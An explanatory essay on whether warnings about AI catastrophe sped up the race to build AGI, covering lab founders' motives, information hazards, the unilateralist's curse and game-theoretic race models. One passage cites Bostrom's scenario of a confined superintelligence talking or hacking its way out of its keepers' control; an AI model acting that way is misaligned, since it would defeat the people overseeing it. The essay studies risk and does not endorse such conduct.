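# Whether AI risk warnings accelerated the race they warned against

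## What is the claim that warnings sped up the race, and what would prove it?

Since about 2000, a small group of writers has argued that machines more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Some of their readers later founded or funded the companies that now compete to build such machines. Critics of the industry and a few of the founders have since claimed that the warnings sped up the race the writers had warned against.

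The best-known version comes from one of those founders, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On 3 February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Yudkowsky is an American writer who has argued for some two decades that AI more capable than humans would, by default, kill everyone. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), a newsletter item from the same month, reprints the post. In it, Altman says that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision to start openai". He also says that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind, the AI company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010, to raise money when AGI was "extremely outside the overton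 window", the range of ideas that respectable people would discuss.

The post was partly a taunt, since it credited Yudkowsky with hastening the thing he most fears. Altman went on to joke that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it. Konstantinou calls the line a quip in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, and the superlative ("than anyone else") is probably part of the joke. The three specific claims should be taken more seriously, because each concerns an event that other people witnessed. In December 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met. If so, whatever influence he had on Altman came through his writing or through other people.

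Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, went much further in June 2024, in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. "Doomers" is the usual mocking name for people who expect advanced AI to end in disaster. Torres thought it plausible to argue that without them "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all". Much of the case is a list of people who warned about AI and also funded or founded companies building it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, called AGI by far the biggest risk of the century and invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Elon Musk signed a letter in early 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

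Torres counts Musk, Altman, Legg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among those who voiced doomer fears. Without these men, the companies they founded would not exist, more or less by definition. But the question about warnings is the narrower one of what the same men would have done without the arguments about catastrophe.

The writers' intentions don't settle the question either, because the claim is about the effects of their warnings. According to a line quoted in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people who worry about AI, everyone in the early 2010s was trying above all to avoid an AI race. That may well be true, but the warnings could still have sped one up.

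### The people and the terms

Yudkowsky wanted to build advanced AI before he began warning against it. In 1998, Konstantinou recounts, he declared that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity", meaning the point at which technology changes too fast for people to follow. In 2000 he and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Until 2006 its stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. He came to think that such a machine would be fatal unless its builders first solved what people now call alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that fit human values. The institute was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and now argues that development should stop.

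Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who worked at Oxford for many years, put related arguments into academic form. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. It also popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The term matters to the dispute because such a lead would be both a danger and a prize.

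Two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists, spread these ideas. The rationalists grew up around LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky started in 2009 for studying clear thinking and its failures, where members often discussed AI. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of them came to rank AI among the most pressing dangers. Both communities have supplied staff and money to the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models of their time.

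### The warnings from 2000 to 2026

The basic idea is older than any of these people. The mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 a machine that could design better machines, and called it the last invention humanity need make, provided that it was docile enough to stay under control. What changed after 2000 was that people organised around the worry. The main dates are these:

- 2000: Bill Joy, a computer scientist, published "Why The Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Yudkowsky's institute opened three months later, at that time to build AI.
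- 2003: Bostrom published the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about a powerful AI with a trivial goal.
- 2008: Yudkowsky set out the case for AI as a global risk in an academic collection, *Global Catastrophic Risks*.
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared. Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking took up the subject in public.
- 2015: Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line that Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* has since held up against his calls for calmer rhetoric.
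- 2023: The pause letter appeared in March. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in May to speak freely, and in the same month Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- 2024: Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a warning letter in June, which Burga (2024), in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, reported.
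- 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- 2026: Researchers resigned from Anthropic with public warnings in February and September. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked for something milder than a pause. Its signatories, according to Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, mostly want to avoid only the very fastest kind of progress.

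The audience for warnings has grown enormously, but its size is a poor guide to their influence on the race. Fortune (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma's resignation post in February drew about 1 million views in 48 hours, and that Jacob Coxon's in September drew more than 100 million within days. Jan Leike's 2024 post, written as he was leaving OpenAI, drew 6.1 million. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all existed before any of these posts, and the warnings that could have affected their founding had very few readers, who happened to include founders and investors. Mass attention matters more to what voters and governments do.

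### Four claims in one

"The warnings sped up the race" runs together at least four claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. AGI work began sooner: someone made a serious, funded attempt to build AGI earlier than anyone otherwise would have.
2. More competitors entered: there are more frontier labs than there would have been.
3. Competitors took more risks: labs tested less or released sooner, because the warnings persuaded them that losing to a rival would be terrible.
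4. States joined in: governments came to treat AGI as something to reach before other governments do.

Altman's post bears only on the first two, not on recklessness or governments. Early interest and DeepMind's funding suggest that work began sooner, and the decision to start OpenAI suggests that another competitor entered. Torres moves between claims of very different size even within one sentence, writing that without Yudkowsky's conference DeepMind "might not have gotten off the ground — or at least not when it did". If DeepMind would have started anyway two years later, the conference changed history much less than if the company would never have started.

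Starting earlier also does not necessarily mean finishing earlier. According to OpenAI's own timeline (2024), its staff realised in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. If computing was the bottleneck, a lab that opened in 2010 may have spent part of its head start waiting for better and cheaper chips. On the other hand, a small push can have a large effect on a field with very few people in it. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman as saying it is "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project.

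Warnings could increase the number of competitors while reducing their average recklessness. Suppose the warnings prompted worried people to found a lab that would not otherwise exist, and this lab tests its models more carefully than its rivals do. Whether that makes everyone safer depends on how the rivals respond to the extra competitor, so we can't tell by counting labs.

The idea that governments would compete over intelligent machines predates Yudkowsky and Bostrom. According to Timelines Wiki, Cecil Maxwell predicted in the 1966 book *Other Worlds than Ours* that major nations would have to hand control to "mechanical ministers" or be dominated by nations that had. Anyone who blames the recent warnings for national rivalry has to show that officials got the idea from those warnings and not from older thinking.

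### Warnings, money and introductions

The people who gave the warnings also did other things, some of which would have helped AGI along regardless of what anyone said about extinction. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Summit in 2006 with the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was optimistic about AGI. DeepMind's founders reached Thiel around the time of the 2010 summit, and he became an early backer. Introducing founders to an investor is different from warning about AI, and a conference with only optimists on stage might have led to the same investment.

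Yudkowsky's change of mind makes it even harder to tell whether his warnings drew people into AGI. The mailing list he created in 2001, to which Legg contributed, was advertised as a place to discuss "strategies to accelerate the Singularity". If that drew Legg in, Yudkowsky did influence him, but through enthusiasm rather than warnings. Altman's remark that Yudkowsky got people interested in AGI would be true either way.

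Tallinn's investment is easier to attribute to the warnings. Torres reports that Yudkowsky's blog posts convinced Tallinn that AGI could be an existential risk, and Tallinn later led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. The warning plausibly led to the investment, though other investors might still have filled the round without him.

The effects of technical skill also have to be separated from the effects of warnings. Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, had helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off much of the later progress in AI. At most, the warnings explain why he used his skill at OpenAI rather than at Google. They don't account for what that skill contributed.

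### What would count as evidence

The effect of the warnings is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. All three of Altman's claims could be true and this difference could still be close to zero. If DeepMind would have found another investor within six months, then the introduction to Thiel saved it six months at most. Historians call an event overdetermined when it had several causes, any one of which would have been enough, and the founding of a technology company in a booming field could well be overdetermined. So the evidence has to show both that warnings moved someone to act and that nothing else would have moved that person, or someone like them, at about the same time.

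Documents from the time are the best evidence for the first job, because their writers did not know how things would turn out and often did not expect outsiders to read them. In 2017 Musk, who was then funding OpenAI, implored a gathering of US governors to regulate AI before it was too late. Gregory's *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* compares this plea with an email Sutskever had sent Musk less than a week earlier, which described a path to dominance for OpenAI and advised it to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". The email shows that the leaders of the project Musk was funding intended to win, whereas the speech alone suggests that he wanted everyone to slow down.

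Even private documents can be ambiguous about motive. The programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022, which came out in Musk's lawsuit against him. Altman proposed releasing a small language model soon, "before Stability or someone else does", partly because this would make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Someone who feared a crowded race might want that, but so might any businessman with competitors. A document is the best evidence of motive when a person acting from fear would have done something different from a person acting from self-interest.

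The reasons founders give later are weaker evidence. Fear for humanity is a more flattering motive than wealth or rivalry, and people tend to remember their own motives favorably. Many of the accounts also come from people who were in conflict at the time. In an account written against Musk during their legal dispute, OpenAI says he demanded majority equity and full control, and wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. OpenAI chose what to include, so the details call for caution, but control and ownership were clearly at issue alongside the mission. Fortune (2023) also reports a personal rivalry, in which Musk's friendship with Google co-founder Larry Page ended over the contest to recruit Sutskever.

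A bigger worry than lying is that a founder may be sincere about the danger, and sincerely believe that it moved him, when ambition would have led him to do the same thing. Torres, Konstantinou and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* all cite Altman's post, so together they give us only one witness to the origins of OpenAI.

Timing can rule out some explanations. Legg wrote on LessWrong in 2011 that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century", but DeepMind was by then a year old, so the remark cannot show that his fear came before the company. His earlier exchanges with Yudkowsky are more relevant. DeepMind also predates AlexNet, so that breakthrough cannot explain why its founders started when they did. OpenAI was announced in December 2015, after both AlexNet and *Superintelligence*, and the dates alone cannot separate their influence. Timelines Wiki names ChatGPT's success as the likely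 trigger for the rush that followed its release in late 2022. A warning could have caused that rush only indirectly, by helping to create OpenAI.

Comparison is the most promising test for the second job, and the hardest to carry out. Ideally one would look at how fast capable builders moved without ever having heard the warnings, but there may be none among the founders of the leading American labs. The next best comparison is with people who heard the warnings and dismissed them. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Page regards superintelligent AI as "just the next step in evolution" and has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has said that "we should not resist succession" by machines. Clearly people can want to build AGI without being frightened into it. It is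 less clear how quickly such people would have moved on their own, because Google bought DeepMind, which Yudkowsky's circle had helped to get its first funding.

In 2004 the legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the dangers of AGI at some length in a book on catastrophes, apparently without drawing on Yudkowsky or Bostrom. MIRI later remarked on his independence. If others were reaching similar worries on their own, there would still have been warnings without those two writers, though perhaps a few years later and from people with fewer friends among investors.

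## How can a warning about AI attract people to build it?

A warning that AI could kill everyone may well discourage most of the readers it affects from building it. It can have the opposite effect on a few, because the case that AI is dangerous supplies most of the premises of an argument for building AGI first. Readers get from the first argument to the second in four steps.

Before people try to build AGI, they have to think it could be built. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gave a general reason why few respectable people would discuss such a thing: able researchers avoid topics that attract crackpots because they fear for their reputations. When an Oxford philosopher treats AGI as a serious danger, it becomes more respectable both to study the danger and to try to build AGI.

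They also learn from the warning that AGI would be immensely powerful, since a machine would have to be to overpower humanity. Bostrom wrote in the same paper that a superintelligence that could only exchange text with its keepers might talk or hack its way out and then develop new technologies. Some readers will see this as a reason not to build one, while others will see a description of the most valuable invention in history. A September 2026 article in Down To Earth, *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*, compares AGI to a genie whose lamp everyone wants to hold.

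A warning can convince readers that AGI is coming. Writers who want people to prepare have good reason to stress this, since few will prepare for something that may never happen. But readers who believe it can no longer expect to avoid the danger just by not building AGI. If they thought nobody else could build it, their fear would give them no reason to build it themselves.

The argument for joining the race is that if someone will build AI anyway, it should be someone careful, and most people consider themselves careful. Altman made a version of this argument to Musk in a May 2015 email. Jacob Coxon attributes it to his former colleagues at Anthropic. In the resignation post quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he says they believe that "no one else will act responsibly", so they must do it themselves. He was explaining why people stay at a lab in 2026, not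 why anyone founded one.

Some critics doubt that the fear was real. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that people have often dismissed the executives' warnings as marketing. Alexander (2026) answers in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the leaders of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. That is a good answer to the charge of marketing, and the timing is also what we'd expect if fear led them to build AI, though it doesn't prove that fear was the cause.

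A founder who responds to the warning by building AGI agrees that it is coming and would be powerful, but thinks good people could manage it. Someone who believed Yudkowsky's whole argument would expect a careful team to lose control of superintelligence just as a careless one would. So a warning is most likely to attract builders when it convinces readers that AGI would be powerful, but they see losing control of it as only a possibility.

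### Attention hazards

A warning can attract people to build AI without revealing a secret. I. J. Good had already published the basic idea in 1965. Bostrom's paper uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk created by merely drawing notice to data or ideas that are already public. This is a type of information hazard, which he defines as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb.

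Drawing attention to an idea matters because a person could try countless things, and most of them lead nowhere. In Bostrom's example, an attacker is choosing a weapon, and defenders who talk mainly about viruses show him that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The better the defenders are at finding their own weakest points, the more useful their conclusions are to him. An ambitious programmer in 2010 also had countless projects to choose from, and he could learn from the warnings which one some very clever people thought would decide the future.

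The comparison is imperfect. Bostrom's attacker wants to do harm, but the founders of the labs say they wanted to prevent it, so the warnings would have had to give them a motive as well as a target. His definition also covers only true information, and nobody knew in 2010 whether AGI was near or inevitable, though a false claim of inevitability could attract people just as well as a true one.

How much harm a warning does by drawing attention to AGI also depends on whether the reader was already interested in it. Someone who had decided to pursue AGI before reading Yudkowsky didn't get the idea from him. Since ChatGPT's release, hardly anyone has needed an essay to bring AGI to their attention. Bostrom notes that showing something is possible can make others more likely to try it, and a working product shows this better than any argument. If the warnings were an attention hazard, they probably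 did most of their harm before late 2022.

Fiction may be riskier than argument. Bostrom has a separate term, evocation hazard, for the risk that a vivid description will stir up states of mind that dry prose wouldn't. Marc Stiegler, a science-fiction writer, has recalled that he and Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularized the idea of the Singularity, left some stories unwritten for fear that a reader would act on them. We can't know whether the stories would have had that effect. Vinge still published his essay on the coming Singularity in 1993, so he held back particular stories but not the general idea.

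This quiet restraint is different from trying to silence other people, which tends to backfire. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An adversary who sees someone hiding an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable.

Bostrom considered whether the study of existential risk could do more harm than good. He thought it possible, and expressed the opposite view only as a hope ("one likes to believe"). He closed with two opposed responses, holding back some fields of knowledge or supporting free inquiry and accepting the harm, and did not choose between them. Three years later he published *Superintelligence*, so he presumably judged that this warning was worth the risk.

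### Why a few readers are enough

Most people who read about the dangers of AI do nothing about it. The mechanism can still work because a lab needs very few founders. Readers can drop out at any of the four steps, but if three in eight of those who reach each step complete it, about 2% complete all four.

Suppose 100 readers have the talent and connections to start a lab, and each has a 2% chance of doing so. The chance that none does is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one new lab is about 87%. The chance of two or more is about 60%. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the 2%, and they assume that the readers decide independently. If all of them needed money from the same cautious investor, the chance of at least one lab would be lower.

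The warning accounts for only part of the 87%. If each reader had a 1% chance of founding a lab without it, the chance of at least one lab was already 63%. Deterring half the readers would only roughly cancel the increase. If the warning put fifty of the hundred off AI for life and left the other fifty with a 2% chance each, the chance of at least one lab would still be 64%.

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any one member can act for everybody. Each of *N* people wants to act only if the action would do good on balance, but each judges its value with an independent random error. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When the errors follow a bell curve and the true value is one standard deviation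 below zero, a single person makes this mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that someone acts is about 50% with four people and 58% with five.

The harm in this model comes from the most optimistic person deciding for everyone, even though nobody is selfish or biased. The larger the group, the more optimistic that person is likely to be. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their possible examples is Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who saw in 1939 that fission might make a bomb possible and at first decided to tell no one. He changed his mind when war broke out because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb too. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

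The model assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. A founder could object that this doesn't fit his case, because his argument for joining the race depends on his being safer than the others. But the curse then applies to his estimate of his own safety. If many people consider whether they would build AI the most safely, those who go ahead will tend to have overrated themselves.

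The remedy is to require more than a favorable estimate before acting. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, each of four people should act only if they estimate the action's value to be at least one standard deviation above zero. A simpler rule is to imagine a vote among everyone able to act, and to go ahead only if most would approve. Under this rule, someone who worried about AGI and was considering founding a lab to build it would have to ask whether most others able to start one would want him to.

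Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favor this advice. Dissidents and mavericks have achieved a great deal against the wishes of their peers, and Daniel Ellsberg would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to his colleagues. An essay called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better. A stronger reply for AGI is that humanity survived the mistakes of every maverick in the historical record, so we can learn little from that record about mistakes humanity would not survive.

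The unilateralist's curse also applies to the people who write warnings. Any one of them can publish, so whether a warning comes out usually depends on the writer who is most optimistic about its effects. Stiegler and Vinge could have chosen not to write their stories, but they couldn't have stopped other people from writing theirs.

### Does joining the race make a disaster less likely?

The argument for joining the race can be sound. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if an existing competitor builds AGI first and 10% if a more careful newcomer does, and the newcomer has a 25% chance of winning. If the newcomer joins, the risk is three quarters of 20% plus one quarter of 10%, or 17.5%, which is 2.5 points lower than if it stays out.

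This assumes that the newcomer hurries nobody. If the extra competition raises every team's risk by 3 points, the total becomes 20.5%, and joining has made matters worse. In general, joining helps only if the newcomer's chance of winning, multiplied by its advantage in safety, is greater than the risk it adds by hurrying everyone. Small changes in the other assumptions can also cancel the benefit:

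| Assumption | Risk if the newcomer stays out | Risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 20% | 17.5% |
| Joining raises every team's risk by 3 points | 20% | 20.5% |
| The newcomer is no safer than its rivals, and joining raises every team's risk by 1 point | 20% | 21% |
| The newcomer takes all its wins from a rival that is just as careful | 20% | 20% |
| There is a 20% chance that nobody else would ever build AGI | 16% | 17.5% |

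In the fourth case, two existing teams have equal chances, one with a risk of 10% and the other with 30%. The newcomer takes half of the careful team's chances and none of the reckless team's, so the overall risk doesn't fall. This could easily happen if two careful labs compete for the same worried researchers and donors. In the last case, the newcomer's entry makes AGI certain, and the risk goes up even though the newcomer is safer and doesn't make anyone else hurry. The founder was wrong to believe that AGI was coming anyway.

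To apply the argument, a founder has to know his chance of winning, how dangerous he and his rivals would each be if they won, which rivals he would displace, how likely AGI is to be built without him, and how much he would speed up the others. How much he would speed them up depends partly on what race models call enmity, which is how much worse a team considers a rival's safe victory than its own. No founder could have known most of these things.

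One reply is that a newcomer does little to speed up AI development, because others would soon do the same work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has said this about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He thought other techniques worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed the method anyway as it grew more useful. The essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* counters that few people worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT, so a discovery that seemed obvious to them might have come years later without them. It also argues that small accelerations quickly add up if every safety researcher excuses their own.

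The essay also claims that a small gain made early has a large effect later, because progress compounds. A commenter pointed out that this does not follow if progress is exponential. If AI doubles in capability every year, a 10% jump in capability brings every later milestone forward by about seven weeks, whether it comes early or late. The claim could hold if the growth rate itself rises with capability. In a simple model where it does, a 10% jump cuts the remaining time to AGI by about 9%, which is nearly two years when AGI is 20 years away and about two months when it is two years away. Nobody knows which model is closer to the truth, so the harm done by an early entrant could be slight or considerable.

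Founders are also poorly placed to judge their own caution. They know their own good intentions but see only their rivals' conduct, which is bound to look worse. If several labs each believe they are the safest, at most one of them is right. Founders' intentions also matter less than how the company will behave years later, with new staff and impatient investors. Anyone who finds a reason to build stands to gain money and prestige, and the essay concludes that such reasons should be overwhelming, not merely plausible. A commenter who had worked on safety at DeepMind and at an academic center said the pressures he knew discouraged building, since his colleagues dreaded contributing to the problem and would have lost status by it. That may well be true of researchers, but founders have to raise money.

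### How the same warnings slow AI down or make it safer

The warnings also draw people into AI safety work, which can reduce the risk whichever team wins. In the original example, a safety technique that cut every team's risk by 3 points would exactly offset the harm from the added hurry. Many potential recruits are researchers who worry about AI but have carried on working on it. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

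Some builders do stop. Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, left the industry. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and according to Financial Express he concedes that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger has stayed, though his fear is much the same as Coxon's. A company can usually replace someone who leaves, and if the most worried people go first, those who remain may also be less careful on average.

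Employees can do more by acting together. Ghaffary reports that in late July 2026 more than 1,000 staff at the major AI companies signed a petition for some way to slow development. After Coxon's resignation, some employees pressed their executives for a pause, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, and Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. But Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to go public within a year and feared that an agreement to pause would break antitrust law. American companies also worried about falling behind Chinese ones.

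Warnings can also prepare regulators, who can make a rule that binds every lab instead of deterring people one at a time. If such a rule lowered each of the hundred readers' chances of founding a lab from 2% to 0.2%, the chance of at least one doing so would fall from 87% to 18%. Scientists have managed something similar without a law. Bostrom and colleagues recount that American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had resolved their safety concerns. The moratorium held until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. AI researchers had no such agreement when DeepMind and OpenAI started.

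## Do competitors take more risks when they know how much is at stake?

Once several teams are trying to build AGI, warnings can also affect how carefully each team works. A team has a reason to test more and release later if it becomes convinced that a disaster would be terrible, but a reason to hurry if it becomes convinced that the winner will dominate everyone else. Many warnings about superintelligence contain both claims. Nobody has measured which has the stronger effect inside a real lab, and most research on the question consists of mathematical models.

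Much of this work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

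Every team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability matters relative to skipping precautions. When μ = 1, the least capable team possible, taking no precautions, would tie with the most capable team possible taking every precaution.

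### Why a close rival makes the leader less careful

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. By going just below it, the second team gets an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). So it will undercut the leader whenever

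*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, for example, it chooses 0.6. If it chose 0.8, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is worth more to that team than the 0.4 it would get by losing. At 0.6, the second team would get 0.3 either way, so it has no reason to undercut the leader. The leader always wins but runs a 40% risk of disaster, which comes entirely from the precautions it gives up to stay ahead.

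The overall risk of disaster is the average over all possible leads. With two teams and μ = 1, small leads are more common than large ones (the density of Δ is 2(1 − Δ)), and the average risk is *e* − *e*²/3. This is 2/3 at an enmity of 1 and about 0.42 at an enmity of 0.5, which agrees with the paper's general formula.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, each of *n* teams has the same chance of winning, 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. At enmity *e*, winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains *se*ε/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). For two teams with μ = 1, that gives a safety level of 1/2 at an enmity of 1, and complete safety at an enmity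 of 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out a case where each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
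| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge depends on the number of teams, their enmity and μ. Public knowledge is less risky at an enmity of 0.5, but with two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the risk is 42% with public knowledge and 33% with private knowledge. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. With public knowledge, the winner can be reckless whenever the top two teams are close.

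Adding teams increases the risk in every column of the table. There is an exception when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because a larger field is then more likely to contain a team strong enough to be careful. Fewer teams are safer in most situations, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge. If warnings led people to found extra labs, the model gives a reason to think the warnings also made existing labs less careful.

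The paper's result about information, which it calls surprising, concerns information about capabilities. The teams in the model know the stakes from the start and never learn that AI is more dangerous or more valuable than they had thought, so the result doesn't show that warnings backfire.

### How beliefs about the stakes change the risk

Beliefs about the stakes enter the model through enmity. Setting one's own win at 1 and disaster at 0 is only a choice of scale. If a team puts its own values on the three outcomes, we can recover its enmity from them:

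*e* = (own win − rival's win) / (own win − disaster)

A team that values its own win at 100, a rival's win at 80 and a disaster at −100 has an enmity of 20/200, or 0.1. If it comes to believe the rival would use AGI to subjugate it, and so values the rival's win at −80, its enmity rises to 180/200, or 0.9. The next table applies the formula to four sets of beliefs, for two teams with public capabilities and μ = 1.

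| What both teams believe | Own win | Rival's win | Disaster | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's win would be nearly as good as one's own | 100 | 80 | −100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| A rival would use AGI to dominate | 100 | −80 | −100 | 0.9 | 63% |
| A rival would dominate, and a disaster would be far worse | 100 | −80 | −1,000 | 0.16 | 15% |
| Everything matters ten times as much | 1,000 | 800 | −1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |

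The last row shows that teams behave exactly as before if a warning only convinces them that more is at stake, raising all three values in proportion. How careful they are depends on how bad losing to a rival looks compared with a disaster. A warning that whoever builds AGI first will gain great power (the strategic-advantage message) makes teams less careful because it lowers the value of a rival's win. They become more careful when warned that AI could kill everyone, which lowers the value of disaster. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains both warnings, so it could have made one reader more cautious and another more reckless.

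The uncontrollability message, that no one who builds superintelligence will be able to control it, is harder to represent in the model. Suppose both teams believe that even complete safety gives them only a one in ten chance of avoiding disaster. Every expected payoff then shrinks to a tenth, so both teams choose the same safety levels as before. This seems absurd because sensible people who believed the message would stop, but the model doesn't include that option. It assumes that someone always builds AI, and each team decides only how carefully to do it.

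A warning can have more effect in a model that lets competitors stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states that either race toward superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. It separates the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 to 1, from the harm from losing control, *C*, which has no upper limit. In the older model's terms, enmity would be *W*/(1 + *C*). With *W* = 1, raising *C* from 0 to 9 lowers enmity from 1 to 0.1.

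When *C* is low and the states are evenly matched, both race. When it is very high, both pause out of self-interest. In between, each state may prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race but will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. In other situations, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite expert statements and opinion polls. These are weak evidence of what governments think, since their views may differ from the public's. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence.

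Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach similar conclusions about the two halves of a warning. They give two reasons why a state may fear a rival's victory. The states may already be enemies. The United States, for example, would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Or the technology may be so powerful that losing would be dangerous whoever won, unlike a slightly better fighter jet. In either case, greater enmity never makes states safer and often makes them less safe. But when the average damage from a disaster rises, expected safety rises or stays the same.

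So the models mostly give the same direction for each effect. We can't use them to estimate the size of either effect on a real person, because nobody knows what value someone like Altman or Musk placed on a rival's victory before and after reading about superintelligence. Explaining how Washington and Beijing came to see each other's victory requires the history of their rivalry.

### What if the leader might lose anyway?

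Much of the danger in the original model comes from assuming that the team with the higher score always wins and the other loses, however small the gap. A tiny cut in safety can therefore decide the outcome. In real research, a small lead doesn't guarantee a win, and the runner-up may still do well. Several AI companies, for example, already sell competing models. If payoffs changed gradually with a team's position, a small cut in safety would gain it only a little, so it would have less reason to make one.

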